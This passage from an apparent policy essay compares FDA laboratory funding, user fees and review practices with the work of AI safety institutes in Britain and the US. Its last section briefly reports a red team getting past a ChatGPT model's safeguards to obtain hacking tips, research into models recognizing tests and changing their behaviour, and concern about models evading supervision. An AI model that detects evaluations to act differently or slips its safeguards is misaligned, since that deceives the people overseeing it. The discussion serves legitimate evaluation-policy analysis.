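CDER also does its own manufacturing research. *FDA officials tout progress and achievements in advanced manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2021) reports that CDER's leaders said "significant funding" from Congress had helped to pay for more of it. Reviewers can learn things from this research that they can't learn from a site visit, where the company decides what to run. On a small line in an FDA laboratory, an engineer can add a tracer to the powder, measure how long the tracer takes to come out, and then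 change the speed or use stickier powder to see when the blender stops behaving as the equation predicts.

The main thing the program misses is technology that no company has yet brought to it. In 2021 the National Academies identified manufacturing innovations that CDER was likely to encounter, and the agency followed with the FRAME initiative to prepare its rules for them. The National Academies' work had a similar purpose to CBER's horizon scanning, but it was done outside the agency.

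### Advice that is hard to take back

Reviewers learn different things from OSEL's benchmarks and CDER's program. OSEL gave 28 groups the same nozzle to simulate and learned how wrong a typical simulation could be, which nobody could have learned from one company's file. It could also publish everything. But the measurements appeared in 2011 and the final guidance on credibility in 2023, and many device companies had to submit simulations in between. CDER's team learns about the equipment a company is installing, often before the application exists, so its knowledge is less likely to become outdated. Much of what it learns is confidential, though, and it has no blinded comparison for judging whether the company's methods are typical or accurate.

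Early advice also makes it harder for the FDA to reject an application later. Suppose a reviewer looks at plans for a continuous line and raises no objection to the blender, and the company then spends two years and a great deal of money building the line. If the reviewer later realizes that the company has measured τ badly, rejecting the application means admitting that the problem was visible in the plans. Even if everyone acts honestly, the reviewer may be tempted to accept a weak explanation instead.

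Refusing to give early advice would be a poor solution, because the company might build the same faulty line and patients would wait longer for the drug. Having an entirely different team do the final review would keep it independent but waste much of what the first team had learned. As a compromise, one experienced reviewer who had not advised the company could read the final application. Graduation helps a little because later applications go to people who gave no advice, but the original team trained them and may have passed on its assumptions.

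CDRH protects itself by not vouching for its published tools in any particular use. A reviewer can therefore still reject results from one, although this makes the tools less valuable to companies. CDRH's rules for simulations are a better solution. The FDA can comment on a company's plan in advance, but once the results are in, the company has to make its case again and explain any goal it missed. A reviewer who approved of the plan can then reject the evidence without contradicting the earlier advice.

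## Who pays for the research

Research like the blood-pump studies can need money for ten years or more before it helps a reviewer, but Congress sets the FDA's budget one year at a time. The agency also collects user fees from companies, which by law it can spend only on certain activities, mainly reviewing applications. The fees have paid for many more reviewers, while the laboratories have depended mostly on what Congress appropriates.

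### The 2007 review

In December 2006 the FDA's commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, asked the Science Board whether the agency's science and technology could support its work over the next decade. The board set up a subcommittee of three of its members and 30 other experts. Gail Cassell, a vice president of the drug company Eli Lilly, chaired it. Its members included a former chief executive of Merck, university scientists, a former federal food safety official and a former FDA chief counsel. The subcommittee published its conclusions in *FDA Science and Mission at Risk* (2007).

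The subcommittee concluded that the FDA could no longer fulfill its mission, partly because its scientific base had eroded. The agency's methods for evaluating products had changed little in 50 years. It could not keep up with eight fields, including nanotechnology, robotics, medical imaging and cell-based products. It also had no coherent way of setting scientific priorities across its centers. At NCTR, other agencies paid for much of the research and chose its topics, so the work might not meet reviewers' needs even if the center's scientists wanted to help them.

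The workforce was also too small and lacked important skills. CDER had only 54 laboratory scientists, not counting fellows and visitors, and about $15 million for all its research. That headcount may have left some people out, since it is surprisingly low for a center that had taken in two research divisions from CBER four years earlier. The subcommittee counted 205 laboratory staff at CDRH and 343 at CBER, again without fellows.

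It also warned that scientists in key fields were leaving the FDA at twice the rate at other government agencies, but this figure came from a 2002 GAO report and was out of date. The FDA had since begun paying retention bonuses. Across the whole agency, the share of employees leaving each year fell from 12 or 13 percent in 2002 to 5 percent in 2006, according to an account quoted in *The Food and Drug Administration*, a budget history by the Congressional Research Service.

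The third problem was the FDA's information systems. As many as 80 percent of its network servers were more than five years old, and its email failed during an investigation of contaminated spinach. The agency kept valuable clinical trial records on paper in warehouses, with no backup. Its system for checking imports sometimes could not distinguish road salt from table salt.

The subcommittee thought that some of the drug and device review funded by user fees might be an exception to this bleak picture. Its report is hard to dismiss as lobbying. Several members came from companies that the FDA regulates and had an interest in faster reviews, but they worried most about food safety and least about the part of the agency that handled their applications.

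### What the repairs would cost

Four members of the House of Representatives asked what it would cost to carry out the recommendations. Cassell replied for the subcommittee in the FDA Science Board's *FDA Science and Mission at Risk* (2008). Excluding rent and user fees, the FDA had about $1.5 billion in fiscal year 2008. The subcommittee wanted Congress to raise this to $3.7 billion by 2013, about two and a half times as much:

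| Purpose | Increase over 2008, in 2009 ($ million) | Increase over 2008, in 2013 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Food supply | 128 | 755 |
| Biological sciences, including drug safety | 136 | 800 |
| Information technology | 75 | 450 |
| Organization of science | 18 | 100 |
| Scientific staff, including training and visiting scientists | 18 | 100 |
| Total | 375 | 2,205 |

The estimate had no separate line for the FDA's own laboratories. Of the $800 million for biological sciences, $450 million was for drug safety, mainly for a network to monitor products already on the market, and $100 million was for the Critical Path Initiative. The other $250 million was for outside collaborations and a new unit to keep up with emerging science.

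This unit would have at least 20 research scientists, working with larger groups at universities and elsewhere. The subcommittee thought that building a complete FDA program in every new field would be neither feasible nor economical. It strongly defended in-house research that nobody else would do, such as developing tests to keep West Nile virus out of donated blood. But for new fields it favored keeping a small group of experts inside the agency and having most of the work done outside, which is close to what supporters of outside research want.

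The figures were rough because the subcommittee had no access to the FDA's internal estimates and relied on public information and its members' experience of running large budgets. FDA officials could not supply a higher figure of their own, because federal agencies have to support the president's budget request.

Former FDA commissioners have been franker about the agency's budget than serving ones. As commissioner, Mark McClellan told Congress that the 2004 budget request would let the agency fund its operations at their current level. In 2007, after leaving, he testified that the agency was overstretched and needed much more money. Another former commissioner, Donald Kennedy, said that when FDA officials tell Congress they are satisfied, they have "their fingers crossed underneath the witness table." Congress therefore has trouble learning from the FDA when a laboratory is short of money.

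### Twice the money and hardly any more staff

The subcommittee blamed two decades of underfunding. It wrote that from 1988 to 2007, Congress passed more than 120 laws that affected the FDA's duties but funded only 646 more employees, a 9 percent increase. It also calculated that the agency had lost more than $300 million to inflation.

The Congressional Research Service reported that the FDA's appropriations roughly doubled between 1980 and 2007, after adjusting for inflation, but that the number of employees paid from appropriations rose by less than 1 percent between 1980 and 2006.

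The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the FDA's costs rose faster than ordinary prices. In 2008 the subcommittee reported that the FDA and the White House budget office accepted 5.8 percent a year as the agency's own rate of inflation. Congress appropriated about $326 million for the FDA in 1980 and about $1,490 million in 2006. If the agency's costs had risen by 5.8 percent in each of those 26 years, it would have needed:

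$326 million × 1.058²⁶ ≈ $1,410 million

On this measure, appropriations grew by about 5 percent in 26 years, much closer to the change in staff. The calculation assumes that the 2008 rate applied throughout. Some of the money also went to new buildings and probably to contractors, whom staff counts leave out. But the calculation shows why members of Congress could believe they had been generous while laboratory managers saw no additional staff.

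The money also did not reach every program equally:

| Program | Change in total budget after inflation, 1980 to 2006 | Change in staff | Share of 2006 budget from fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drugs | +205% | +40% | 41% |
| Biologics | +285% | +93% | 30% |
| Devices and radiological health | +125% | +7% | 14% |
| Animal drugs and feeds | +80% | +15% | 8% |
| Food | +99% | +15% | None |

Of these five programs, food spent the most on research in 2006, and human drugs, which had the most fee money, spent the least. Fees may not be the cause, because drug reviewers already worked mainly from companies' data before companies paid any fees, and biologics had the second-largest research budget despite its large share of fee money. But the table does show that a program's budget can grow without its research growing.

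### What user fees can pay for

Congress created the first large user fees in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, when drug reviews were slow and the federal deficit was growing. Drug companies agreed to pay if the FDA used the money to review applications faster. Third Way's *Ten Things You Need to Know About the FDA User Fee Reauthorizations* lists the main conditions. The FDA can spend the fees only on work connected with approving drugs or devices, it agrees on performance goals with industry, and Congress has to renew the fees every five years.

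The FDA told Congress that it spent $147 million in drug fees in fiscal year 2000, more than 65 percent of it on salaries and benefits, and that the fees funded 1,009 staff years. Companies later began paying similar fees for devices, animal drugs, generic drugs and other products.

Congress wanted the fees to add to its own funding, so it set minimums, which people at the FDA call triggers. The agency can collect and spend drug fees only if both of these are true:

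appropriations for the whole FDA ≥ level before the fees × inflation

appropriated money spent on drug review ≥ level before the fees × inflation

Without these conditions, Congress could cut the FDA's appropriation by a dollar for every dollar companies paid in fees. In 1993, for example, the Clinton administration proposed giving the FDA 14 percent less federal money and making up the difference with $54 million in drug fees and $200 million in fees on other products, according to BioCentury's *Proposed 1994 budget shores up FDA with user fees* (1993).

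The triggers can fail when Congress provides too little money. In 2005 it appropriated less for devices than the minimum in the device-fee law, then lowered the minimum so that the FDA could keep collecting the fees.

Congress can also treat the minimum as a target. The National Academies' *Resources for the Drug Safety System* reported that appropriations for reviewing new drugs stayed roughly flat after inflation once the fees began. Congress kept its promise not to cut this money but left companies to fund most of the growth. The triggers also don't specifically protect research, because the FDA can meet the minimum for the whole agency while moving money out of its laboratories.

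### How a flat budget squeezes everything else

The FDA's budget was tight in the late 1990s. Congress appropriated $819,971,000 for salaries and expenses in fiscal year 1996 and the same amount in 1997, according to the *Table of Estimates And Appropriations*, while drug fees rose from $84.7 million to $87.5 million. For 1998 the administration asked for only $750.9 million in appropriations, 8 percent less, and proposed $131.6 million in new fees.

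If the FDA's costs rose by 3 percent between 1996 and 1997, it needed another $24.6 million to do the same work. The administration had asked for only $3.8 million more, so even its full request would have left most of the gap unfilled. The fees rose by $2.8 million, but the agency could spend that only on drug review.

The trigger for drug review then pushed more of the shortage onto other work. Suppose that $130 million of the $820 million paid for drug review, that appropriations stayed flat for five years and that costs rose by 3 percent a year. Suppose too that the agency as a whole still met its minimum. In first-year dollars, the money left for everything else would be:

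$820 million / 1.03⁵ − $130 million ≈ $577 million

In this example, the rest of the agency would have started with $690 million and lost 16 percent of its buying power. If every program had shared the shortage equally, each would have lost 14 percent. The flat appropriation therefore causes most of the loss, and the trigger adds about 2 percentage points for work outside drug review, including most research.

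FDA officials told GAO that the agency had spent about $250 million between 1994 and 2001 on mandatory pay raises for which Congress had not given it extra money. The FDA had about as many employees in 2001 as in 1992, but about 1,000 more worked on reviewing drugs and biologics and about 1,000 fewer worked on everything else. The fees had paid for roughly that many reviewers, so they shifted staff toward reviews without making the agency larger.

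As officials prepared for the next fee renewal, Jane Henney, then the commissioner, complained that the FDA's position was like a song called "Trying to Get a Dollar Song for a Nickel," BioCentury's *Debating the next PDUFA* reported.

### What happened to research

At first, some fee money went to laboratories. From 1992, about $10 million a year in fees supported FDA research, according to Finn in *Research By FDA Scientists Faces Fiscal Setback*. That was about 12 percent of the drug fees in the 1996 budget. Drug companies then won an agreement to end the practice, apparently in the talks before the first renewal in 1997, and Finn expected the FDA to lose dozens of research jobs.

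The companies' position is understandable, because they had agreed to pay for faster reviews and could not easily see how a laboratory helped their applications. Bernard Schwetz of the FDA argued that the agency's research benefited industry directly. But much of the benefit goes to companies in general or to patients, often years later, so a company negotiating a five-year agreement would rather have more reviewers.

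The laboratories also had few defenders elsewhere. David Korn, who led the 1996 review of FDA research, said that the agency had never explicitly asked Congress to support research and had always buried it in the budget. Many FDA scientists told his subcommittee that managers saw research as one of the first things to cut. Korn thought Congress would listen if companies asked for the money, but around the same time the companies were negotiating to stop paying for the research themselves.

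Review deadlines added to the pressure. A company and the FDA both know when a review is late, but people outside a laboratory may not notice when an experiment slips by six months. In 2002 GAO found that the fee program had increased reviewers' workload and reduced their training. Reviewers at CBER, in particular, skipped training and professional development to meet their goals. The 2007 subcommittee warned that judging staff by how quickly they finish reviews could make drugs less safe.

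Fees can also draw new staff into review when a center's overall size is limited. In fiscal year 1994, CBER had permission to hire 124 people with fee money, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Center for Biologics Evaluation & Research*. It had 784 employees at the time and could have no more than 846 by the end of the year, an increase of 62. Unless some of the 124 had already started work, CBER could have hired them all only if other employees left.

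CBER's laboratory workforce stayed about the same size through several changes of administration, with 420 staff in 2007, including fellows, and about 450 research scientists around 2023. The whole biologics program, however, grew from 979 full-time equivalents in 2006 to 1,730 in the 2025 budget, so laboratory staff fell from about 43 percent of the program to about 26 percent. CBER seems to have kept its laboratories but done most of its hiring elsewhere. These shares are approximate because the counts may define laboratory staff differently and the program totals may leave out fellows.

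Over most of those years, CBER reviewers became less likely to work in a laboratory, even though the center's official argument for having reviewers who also do research hardly changed. Frank Young, a former commissioner, told Congress in 2007 that a reorganization had "eviscerated" research at CBER. The counts don't support that claim for the center as a whole, but they don't measure how much time the scientists had for experiments.

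### What had improved by 2015

The FDA Science Board reviewed the subject again in 2015 and found that the agency had fixed many of the problems from 2007. The FDA had created an Office of the Chief Scientist and a council of senior officials to coordinate research. It had also nearly finished moving to a central campus with modern laboratories, a goal it had pursued for almost half a century. Its drug reviews were faster, and the board thought people questioned the agency's competence less often.

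Congress had helped with a special appropriation that restored earlier cuts, and by approving more fees. The Science Board still found that the FDA had difficulty hiring scientists. Federal pay limits discouraged applicants, and the hiring system was slow. Travel rules also kept staff from scientific conferences. The board wanted the FDA to have the power to hire scientists directly and to pay the most senior ones as much as the president.

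Toxicology had also changed less than the board hoped. Much of the FDA's work still relied on decades-old principles, and the board wanted new money for methods such as growing human tissue on a chip. This matters especially for NCTR, which has another reason to keep doing rodent studies if it can't afford new equipment.

The FDA's duties can grow faster than its funding, and food safety was the clearest example. Congress passed a major food safety law that the Congressional Budget Office expected to cost the FDA nearly $600 million more, but by 2015 Congress had provided only a fraction of that. Lawmakers were also considering a medical innovation bill that would cost the FDA about $1 billion over five years. The board feared that the agency would have to take scientists off product reviews to carry out the bill.

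The board's praise deserves some caution because Cassell, who led the 2007 review, also sat on the 2015 subcommittee and so helped judge how well the FDA had followed her own recommendations. The subcommittee also relied heavily on information and presentations from FDA staff. A new campus and a new office are easy to verify, but it is harder to tell from them whether bench scientists had more time or better research questions.

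### When companies do pay for research

Generic drugs are the main exception to the rule that fees pay for reviews, not research. When Congress introduced fees for generic drugs in 2012, it allowed the FDA to spend some of the money on a research program.

Generic drug companies have good reason to accept a fee that funds FDA research. To sell a copy of a drug, a company usually has to show that the copy delivers the same medicine to the body at the same rate as the original. That is fairly simple for an ordinary tablet but much harder for an inhaler, where the dose depends on the device, the size of the particles and how the patient breathes. If FDA research leads to a reliable laboratory test, every company that wants to copy an inhaler can use it. No single company would want to pay for a test that its rivals could use for free, so charging all of them a fee solves the problem.

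The same reasoning could apply to other shared tests, such as better ways of measuring flu vaccine. A compulsory fee also has an advantage over a consortium like C-Path's, because a company can't stop paying when it dislikes a project.

The objection is that the industry would then pay for the science behind its own regulation. Companies already pay for much of the rest of the agency through fees. These had risen to almost a quarter of the FDA's budget by 2008, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Limited Resources Undermine FDA*, and later to almost 45 percent, according to ASBMB's *Why is the FDA funded in part by the companies it regulates?* The ASBMB article also raises the question of whether the system puts companies' profits ahead of patients' safety. Peter Barton Hutt, a lawyer on the 2007 subcommittee, called the fees destructive to the FDA's mission and wanted to end them, according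 to The Gray Sheet's *FDA User Fees Should Be On Chopping Block* (2007). He and Cassell also testified about the agency's problems at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing.

Companies could benefit without influencing the results of experiments, by favoring research that helps them win approval and opposing research that might find a new hazard. They negotiate the fee agreements with the FDA every five years, and they had used these talks to end the earlier research funding. A laboratory that depended on fees would have reason to worry about displeasing the companies shortly before a renewal.

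The risk is much greater for research that companies would prefer the FDA not to do, so appropriations are a safer way to pay for it. A project that looks for unexpected contaminants in drugs already on sale, for example, could cost companies a great deal, as the nitrosamine recalls did. Fees are a reasonable way to pay for shared tests that help both companies and patients, such as one that shows whether a generic inhaler matches the original.

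The FDA also can't move fee money freely to whatever is most urgent, so laboratories that respond to outbreaks or contaminated drugs still need appropriations. In fiscal year 2020, when COVID-19 was straining the whole agency, CBER spent less fee money than estimated, according to Pink Sheet's *CBER, ORA Saw FY 2020 User Fee Spending Drop*.

### The losses in 2025 and 2026

The cuts of February and April 2025 were much faster than the squeeze of the 1990s, although the administration later asked some people to come back. Published figures show large losses for the agency as a whole, but they are much less clear about laboratories:

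| Organization | What is known about laboratory losses | Budgeted staff for the whole program, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CBER | No published count | Down 10% |
| CDER | No published count | Down 14% |
| CDRH | Dismissals included AI researchers and scientists who helped evaluate imaging devices; some returned | Down 13% |
| NCTR | About 75 of 285 government employees had gone by early April 2025, mostly support staff | No comparable 2025 figure |
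| Field laboratories | The San Juan drug laboratory stopped work; officials later told scientists there and in three other cities to expect a reversal | Spread across several programs |

The percentages are based on the full-time equivalents in the FDA's budget, which include reviewers, inspectors and administrators. If CBER's laboratories had lost staff at the same rate as the rest of its program, they would have lost about 47 of their 450 scientists. But there is no reason to assume the cuts were even. Laboratories might have lost more scientists because their work seemed less urgent, or fewer because managers tried to spare them.

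The more than 1,000 vacancies that Bilodeau reported in November 2026 also cover the whole agency and could include many laboratory jobs or very few. A vacancy is also different from a cut, since the FDA may have the money for a job but be unable to fill it. The Science Board described this problem with pay and slow hiring in 2015.

A count of scientists would also not show the harm from losing support staff, as happened at NCTR. Device companies pressed for the return of dismissed reviewers because the companies' fees help to pay them. Few companies had the same reason to defend toxicologists in Arkansas or chemists in San Juan.

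Food laboratories are especially vulnerable to cuts in congressional appropriations because they have little other money. They account for most of the FDA's 2026 budget for field laboratories, and the food program had no fees in 2006. A company that sells lettuce does not apply to the FDA for approval, so there is no obvious point at which to charge it a fee.

### The next fee renewal

The current drug and device fees expire at the end of September 2027. Congress is very likely to renew them because the FDA would otherwise have to dismiss many of its reviewers. When an earlier renewal was due in 2012, the fees paid for more than half of the FDA's drug and device review. According to O'Leary (2013), members of Congress considered that renewal "must-pass" legislation. They also used the bill to make many other changes to the FDA's powers and duties.

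When Congress renews the drug fees in 2027, it could help the laboratories by letting the FDA spend a fixed share of the fees on research, as it can with generic drug fees, and letting the agency choose the projects. A fixed share would make it harder for managers to divert the money to urgent reviews. But companies could ask for the opposite, and they have more influence in the renewal talks than the laboratories do.

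Congress could also add a minimum for research to the triggers. At present, a government can cut research as long as the FDA's total appropriation and its spending on reviews stay above the existing minimums. Pink Sheet warned that the House's funding plan for fiscal year 2026 could leave the FDA below the level required for it to spend its fees. A research minimum would give laboratories more protection, but it would also put reviewers' salaries at risk whenever Congress did not meet it.

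Appropriations for 2027 are a more immediate problem, because the government's current funding runs out on December 11, 2026. If Congress passes another temporary measure that holds spending flat, the FDA will again have to cover any pay raises and higher prices from the same budget. If costs rose at the 5.8 percent rate from 2008, a laboratory with a flat $10 million budget would lose about $550,000 in purchasing power in a year, which could easily be enough to employ several scientists.

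## What the FDA's experience says about AI safety institutes

Since 2023 several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and research their risks. The institutes face some of the questions that people have argued over at the FDA for decades, such as whether the staff who evaluate products should also do research, and who should pay for that research. But a drug company can't sell a new drug until it has satisfied the FDA, while an AI company can usually decide whether to give an institute access to its model.

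### The British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year (about $88 million), somewhat more than NCTR received for 2026. It also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. Its scientists study how AI could help with cyberattacks, how well safeguards prevent misuse, how to make AI systems behave as intended (alignment) and how to supervise systems that don't (control). Outside researchers do some of the work with grants from the institute's Alignment Project, which had £27 million from several partners by February 2026, according to the institute. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

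The American center is much smaller. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives its funding as $10 million a year, while IFP, a think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the center into law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

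CAISSI evaluates American models under voluntary agreements. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the center's mandate is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to evaluations before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

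The center's director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. In June, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had ordered the center to stop publishing its test results. The Associated Press reported that by November the center had stopped publishing its research and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration also planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

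Some people hope this will bring the center more influence and money. A critic of NCTR might even approve, because NCTR's problem was its distance from decision-makers. But NCTR's scientists could publish their results, so outsiders could judge the work.

### Testing, standards, forecasts and expertise

All four kinds of FDA laboratory work have a counterpart at the institutes, and product testing is the closest match. The UK institute has a red team that imitates attackers. In about six hours, the team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtained hacking tips, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The team reports the weaknesses it finds to companies so they can fix them.

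In another of the institute's tests, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could do it much faster. Results on such a long test can change suddenly. If a model has the same chance of success at every step and can't retry, then:

chance of finishing = (chance of success at each step)³²

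A model that succeeds at 90 percent of steps finishes the attack only 3 percent of the time, but one that succeeds at 98 percent finishes 52 percent of the time. Real models can often retry failed steps, so the change is probably less abrupt, but an institute that ran the test once a year could still miss the change.

The institute has also warned that low-budget tests may understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose a model finds a working attack in 2 percent of its attempts. Ten attempts have an 18 percent chance of revealing this ability, and 200 have a 98 percent chance. The polio vaccine testers of 1955 had much the same problem with small samples. An AI institute has the further problem that an attacker may be able to make more attempts than the institute can.

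The institutes also make testing tools for others to use. The UK institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. CAISSI worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a standardized test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. They usually answered even the questions they classified as potentially dangerous.

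A benchmark is easier to spoil than the reference materials CBER makes for flu vaccines. Many laboratories can use the same flu reference, but if a company trains a model on published test questions, the model's score will overstate its ability. Scale therefore withholds test data. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the agency's platform will also grade models on exclusive data. NCTR hid test data from the teams in its microarray project for the same reason. However, outsiders can't check whether hidden questions are any good.

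AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, still have no standard method of testing. Sayash Kapoor, who studies these evaluations, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could make a serious mistake along the way and still pass, much as contaminated heparin passed a test that measured only clotting.

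FDA modelers estimate the effects of doses that nobody has tested, and the UK's AI Security Institute similarly estimates how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. The institute found that recent open-weight models did about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. On the newer estimate, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed model in January could be available to anyone between May and August. The new estimate is based on only two open-weight models, and the ranges overlap, so the gap may have narrowed less than it seems.

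The last kind of work keeps staff current. For example, the UK institute studies whether models can recognize a test and change their behavior. This expertise is hard to value, but it reaches decision-makers. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter in which the institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute said it was "highly uncertain" about this.

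Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter. The institute will also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Few NCTR projects have been read by anyone so prominent. But Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, so he might have given much the same warning without the letter. The FDA's surveys of its modelers' influence also couldn't show what would have happened without the modeling.

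### An FDA for AI

Several people have used the FDA as a model for AI regulation. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton wants an FDA-style approval system. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Marcus writes that he has argued since 2023 for testing models before their release, perhaps based on how the FDA weighs a drug's risks and benefits. He wants the tests to be independent, transparent and ideally mandatory.

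Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that there can be no real enforcement if the only people able to audit an AI system work for the companies being regulated. Nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned, and nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight to companies. She gives the FDA's oversight of clinical trials as an example of independent verification.

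That example is only partly right, because drug companies run most of those trials and the FDA checks their data. The FDA can rely on companies for evidence because it can reject a drug if the evidence is poor. No company has to prove to either AI institute that its model is safe, so the institutes have to produce much of the evidence themselves.

AI safety institutes also depend on companies for access to models. In April 2026 the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos, a new Anthropic model, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would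 not get to test new models from either company.

An institute can test an open-weight model without asking anyone, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. If companies become less cooperative, the institutes may end up knowing most about open-weight models, which are several months behind the best ones.

The American government has some power to stop a release, but that power doesn't depend on CAISI's findings. An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The government then asks companies for up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before any outside partner gets them. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

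The program is officially voluntary. But *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says the government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days that same month. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that the program had become licensing in practice, and that nobody, including officials, knew what a company had to do to get permission. It also cited reports that the center's staff had been under a stop-work order for much of this period. If so, the officials who held back the models made little use of the government's own testers. When the FDA turns down a drug, it has reviewed the data itself, and it tells the company what is missing.

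FDA reviewers also see how a company makes its product. The New York Times reported that the UK institute's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their leading models. The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, so it may learn some things informally. But the valsartan case, in which a manufacturing change created NDMA in the drug, showed why a regulator needs to know how a product is made.

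Unlike a tablet, an AI model might also behave differently during a test. A reader who replied to Marcus warned that if the test procedure is fixed in advance, companies will train their models to detect the test, as Volkswagen programmed its cars to do with emissions tests. The reader added that the tests would therefore have to be secret and keep changing, which can look unaccountable. NCTR's microarray project suggests a partial answer. An institute could publish its rules and scoring method but hide the test cases until the companies have committed to a final model. This would not help if a model could recognize the general style of a test.

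AI also advances too fast for a research program like NCTR's. A rodent study takes several years, while open models took only months to match the closed ones that the UK institute compared them with. The institute can keep up with new releases only if it hires people who could earn far more elsewhere. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. The FDA also pays less than industry, but the gap is probably much smaller for a toxicologist than for a leading AI researcher.

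### Auditors and examiners inside the companies

Private auditors could avoid some of these problems. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits rather than a regulator that the White House controls. CAISSI's recent history supports his worry about political control, and a private auditor would be harder to silence by changing who its staff report to.

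In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. AI companies would fund it, and independent experts would hold most of its board seats. Companies would at first submit their models for review voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass review before its developer could offer it in the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had instead called for a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the success of a body like FINRA would depend on details of its design.

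Another option is to place examiners inside AI companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being made, while outside researchers usually look at an AI company only after something has gone wrong. An examiner present during training could see changes that a test of the finished model might miss.

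But the 2026 pledges leave companies with a lot of control. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have promoted outside evaluators, but the Associated Press reported that the companies can limit what these evaluators see or stop using them. In September President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

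The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would make the assessors more independent by using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the government's evaluation standards. These centers don't depend on money from AI developers, and they already have secure facilities and relevant staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions.

The FDA's experience suggests that outside evaluators can do much of the work, but that the government needs people who can check it. During the heparin crisis, FDA staff had to judge advice from scientists with ties to the companies involved, and in the ranitidine case they found the error in a private laboratory's test. An AI institute that only read auditors' reports would struggle to catch a similar mistake.

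Examiners who work inside a company may also become reluctant to criticize decisions they watched it make, just as FDA reviewers may become reluctant to criticize a factory after giving early advice on it. An institute could reduce this risk by having someone who has never worked at the company repeat a few of the most important tests.

### Should the same people research and evaluate?

The FDA's record doesn't settle whether doing research makes people better reviewers, because nobody has compared CBER's researcher-reviewers with its full-time reviewers. The best evidence that it does comes from CDER's modelers, whose research uses the same kind of data that they review. This evidence favors letting AI evaluators do research on the models and tests they work with, but it is weaker support for giving every evaluator a separate research program.

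An AI institute could compare a team of people who spend half their time on research with a team of full-time evaluators. CBER never made this comparison, but an AI institute can give both teams copies of the same model at once. Managers could train several hidden faults into an open-weight model, without needing a company's permission, and count how many each team finds. NCTR used hidden controls in a similar way.

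Having the same staff evaluate models and do research could also leave too little time for research, as it has at CBER. If three companies each offer a model for 30 days before release, the institute's researchers could spend most of three months on evaluations. Protected research time would help, but only if managers keep to it when an important model arrives.

### Who chooses the projects?

CAISI's mandate emphasizes cyber, biological and chemical risks and competition with foreign developers. The UK institute also studies how to control AI systems and whether they can copy themselves or evade supervision. CAISI's narrower focus should keep its work close to current threats, but it may miss problems that have not yet appeared in a product, just as an FDA program built only around pending applications might.

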